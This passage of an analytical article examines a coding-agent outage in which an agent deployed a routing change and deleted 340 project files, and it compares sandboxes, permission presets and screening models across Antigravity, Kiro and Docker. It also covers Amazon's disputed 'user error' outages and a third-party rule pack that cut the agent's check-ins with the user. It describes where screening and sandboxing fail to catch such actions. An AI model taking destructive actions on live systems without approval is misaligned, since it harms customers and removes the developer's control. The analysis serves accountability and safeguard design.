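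It is unclear whether screening would have saved the portal. The command "firebase deploy" is routine, and the mistake was in a file that the command read, so a screening model that checked only the command would have detected nothing wrong. To flag this deployment, it would have had to treat every deployment to a live site as risky or compare the new routing with the list of services. A portal developer could have every deployment treated as risky by adding deployments to the actions that always need approval.

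Sandboxes are more predictable. Under the Auto preset, sandboxed commands can reach only the project and some temporary folders, and they have no network access unless the user grants it. A deployment needs the network, so it would have had to run outside the sandbox and go through a check. The sandbox would not have stopped the deletions, because the deleted files were inside the project. Agentpedia's comparison of the October presets shows that all four let the agent write to project files, so even the strictest would not by itself have stopped the 340-file change.

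An earlier version of Antigravity's sandbox was optional and worked only on Macs. The blogger DeepakNess welcomed it in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, but then switched it off because it kept asking for the same command to repair a folder's permissions. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* also shows the command-line tool's settings with the sandbox off, although the agent was set to request review before using its tools. By October, the Default preset had the sandbox on.

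Other vendors have set some limits that settings and rule packs cannot override. The documentation for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, describes built-in restrictions that no configuration can change, and where rules conflict, the strictest one applies. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, lets the author of a shared agent choose how freely the agent acts, but the user's choice always overrides the author's. If the user makes no choice, an author's "autonomous" setting lets the agent run every tool without asking. Docker therefore tells users to review other people's files first, which leaves them in the same position the portal's developer was in at the start.

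Vendors also sell the autonomy that makes these limits necessary. Antigravity 2.0 introduced two commands, as The Context describes: "/grill-me", which makes the agent question the user before starting, and "/goal", which keeps it working until it finishes without asking for input. The reported rule pack similarly had the agent ask questions at the start and none afterwards. Google's commands differ in an important way because they don't remove the permission settings, but they suggest that Google saw the same demand as the pack's author.

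### Amazon's "user error"

An earlier outage at Amazon also raised the question of who is responsible when someone gives a coding agent too much freedom. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had an outage after engineers allowed the coding agent Kiro to make changes, according to a Financial Times report cited by Nolan. Amazon called the cause a "user error".

The argument came up again in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's website and app. Amazon held a meeting about them, which news reports called a "deep dive" and a spokesperson called a regular weekly operations meeting. CNBC and the Financial Times both saw internal documents that named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

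Amazon said publicly that only one of these incidents had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. The company said instead that its systems had allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have".

The deleted reference looks bad, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Somebody may have removed it to protect a product Amazon sells, or because further investigation had shown it to be wrong, since early internal documents often list causes that are only suspected. Both versions could even be correct, if engineers used AI to write a faulty change and a missing limit let the fault spread.

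Amazon also conceded more than the phrase "user error" suggests, since its explanation included both a mistake by the engineers and a failure of the systems that should have contained it. Amazon built Kiro, employed the engineers and ran the systems, so it was responsible whichever cause mattered more. The phrase matters more when a vendor uses it about a customer, because it then shifts responsibility to someone else.

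### Dividing the responsibility

In the portal case, only the developer knew that the project served live customers, and only the developer could keep the deployment credentials away from the agent. Doing so would have taken a few minutes a day and would have prevented the agent from causing the outage under any of Antigravity's settings. The developer therefore bears a real share of the responsibility, even if the rule pack was deceptive.

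How responsibility divides between the developer and Google depends on how the agent got permission to deploy, which nobody has made public. If the developer chose to let every command run, most of the responsibility is theirs, since Google's documentation labels that choice "high autonomy, high risk". If the developer accepted a looser preset because Google recommended it, much of the responsibility is Google's. The same is true if the setting left the decision to a model that a stranger's rule file could influence, because few users would expect that.

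The most difficult case is one in which the developer approved a prompt without reading it. Both the developer and the company could then have prevented the outage with little effort. The developer could have read the prompt. A company that shows people a hundred prompts a day can predict that they will stop reading, and it can group the harmless ones so that a live deployment stands out.

If the harness was Antigravity, Google supplied the harness, the model and the hosting, which gave it an unusual number of chances to help prevent the outage. A Firebase warning that the new routing returned errors on every page would have worked regardless of the agent's settings. If the developer was using another company's harness, that company was responsible for the approval defaults, and Google was responsible only for the model and the hosting.

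Dividing responsibility by percentage would be falsely precise, because either side could have prevented the outage alone. The saved permission settings and the record of approved prompts would show which of these cases applies, and both are probably still on the developer's computer.
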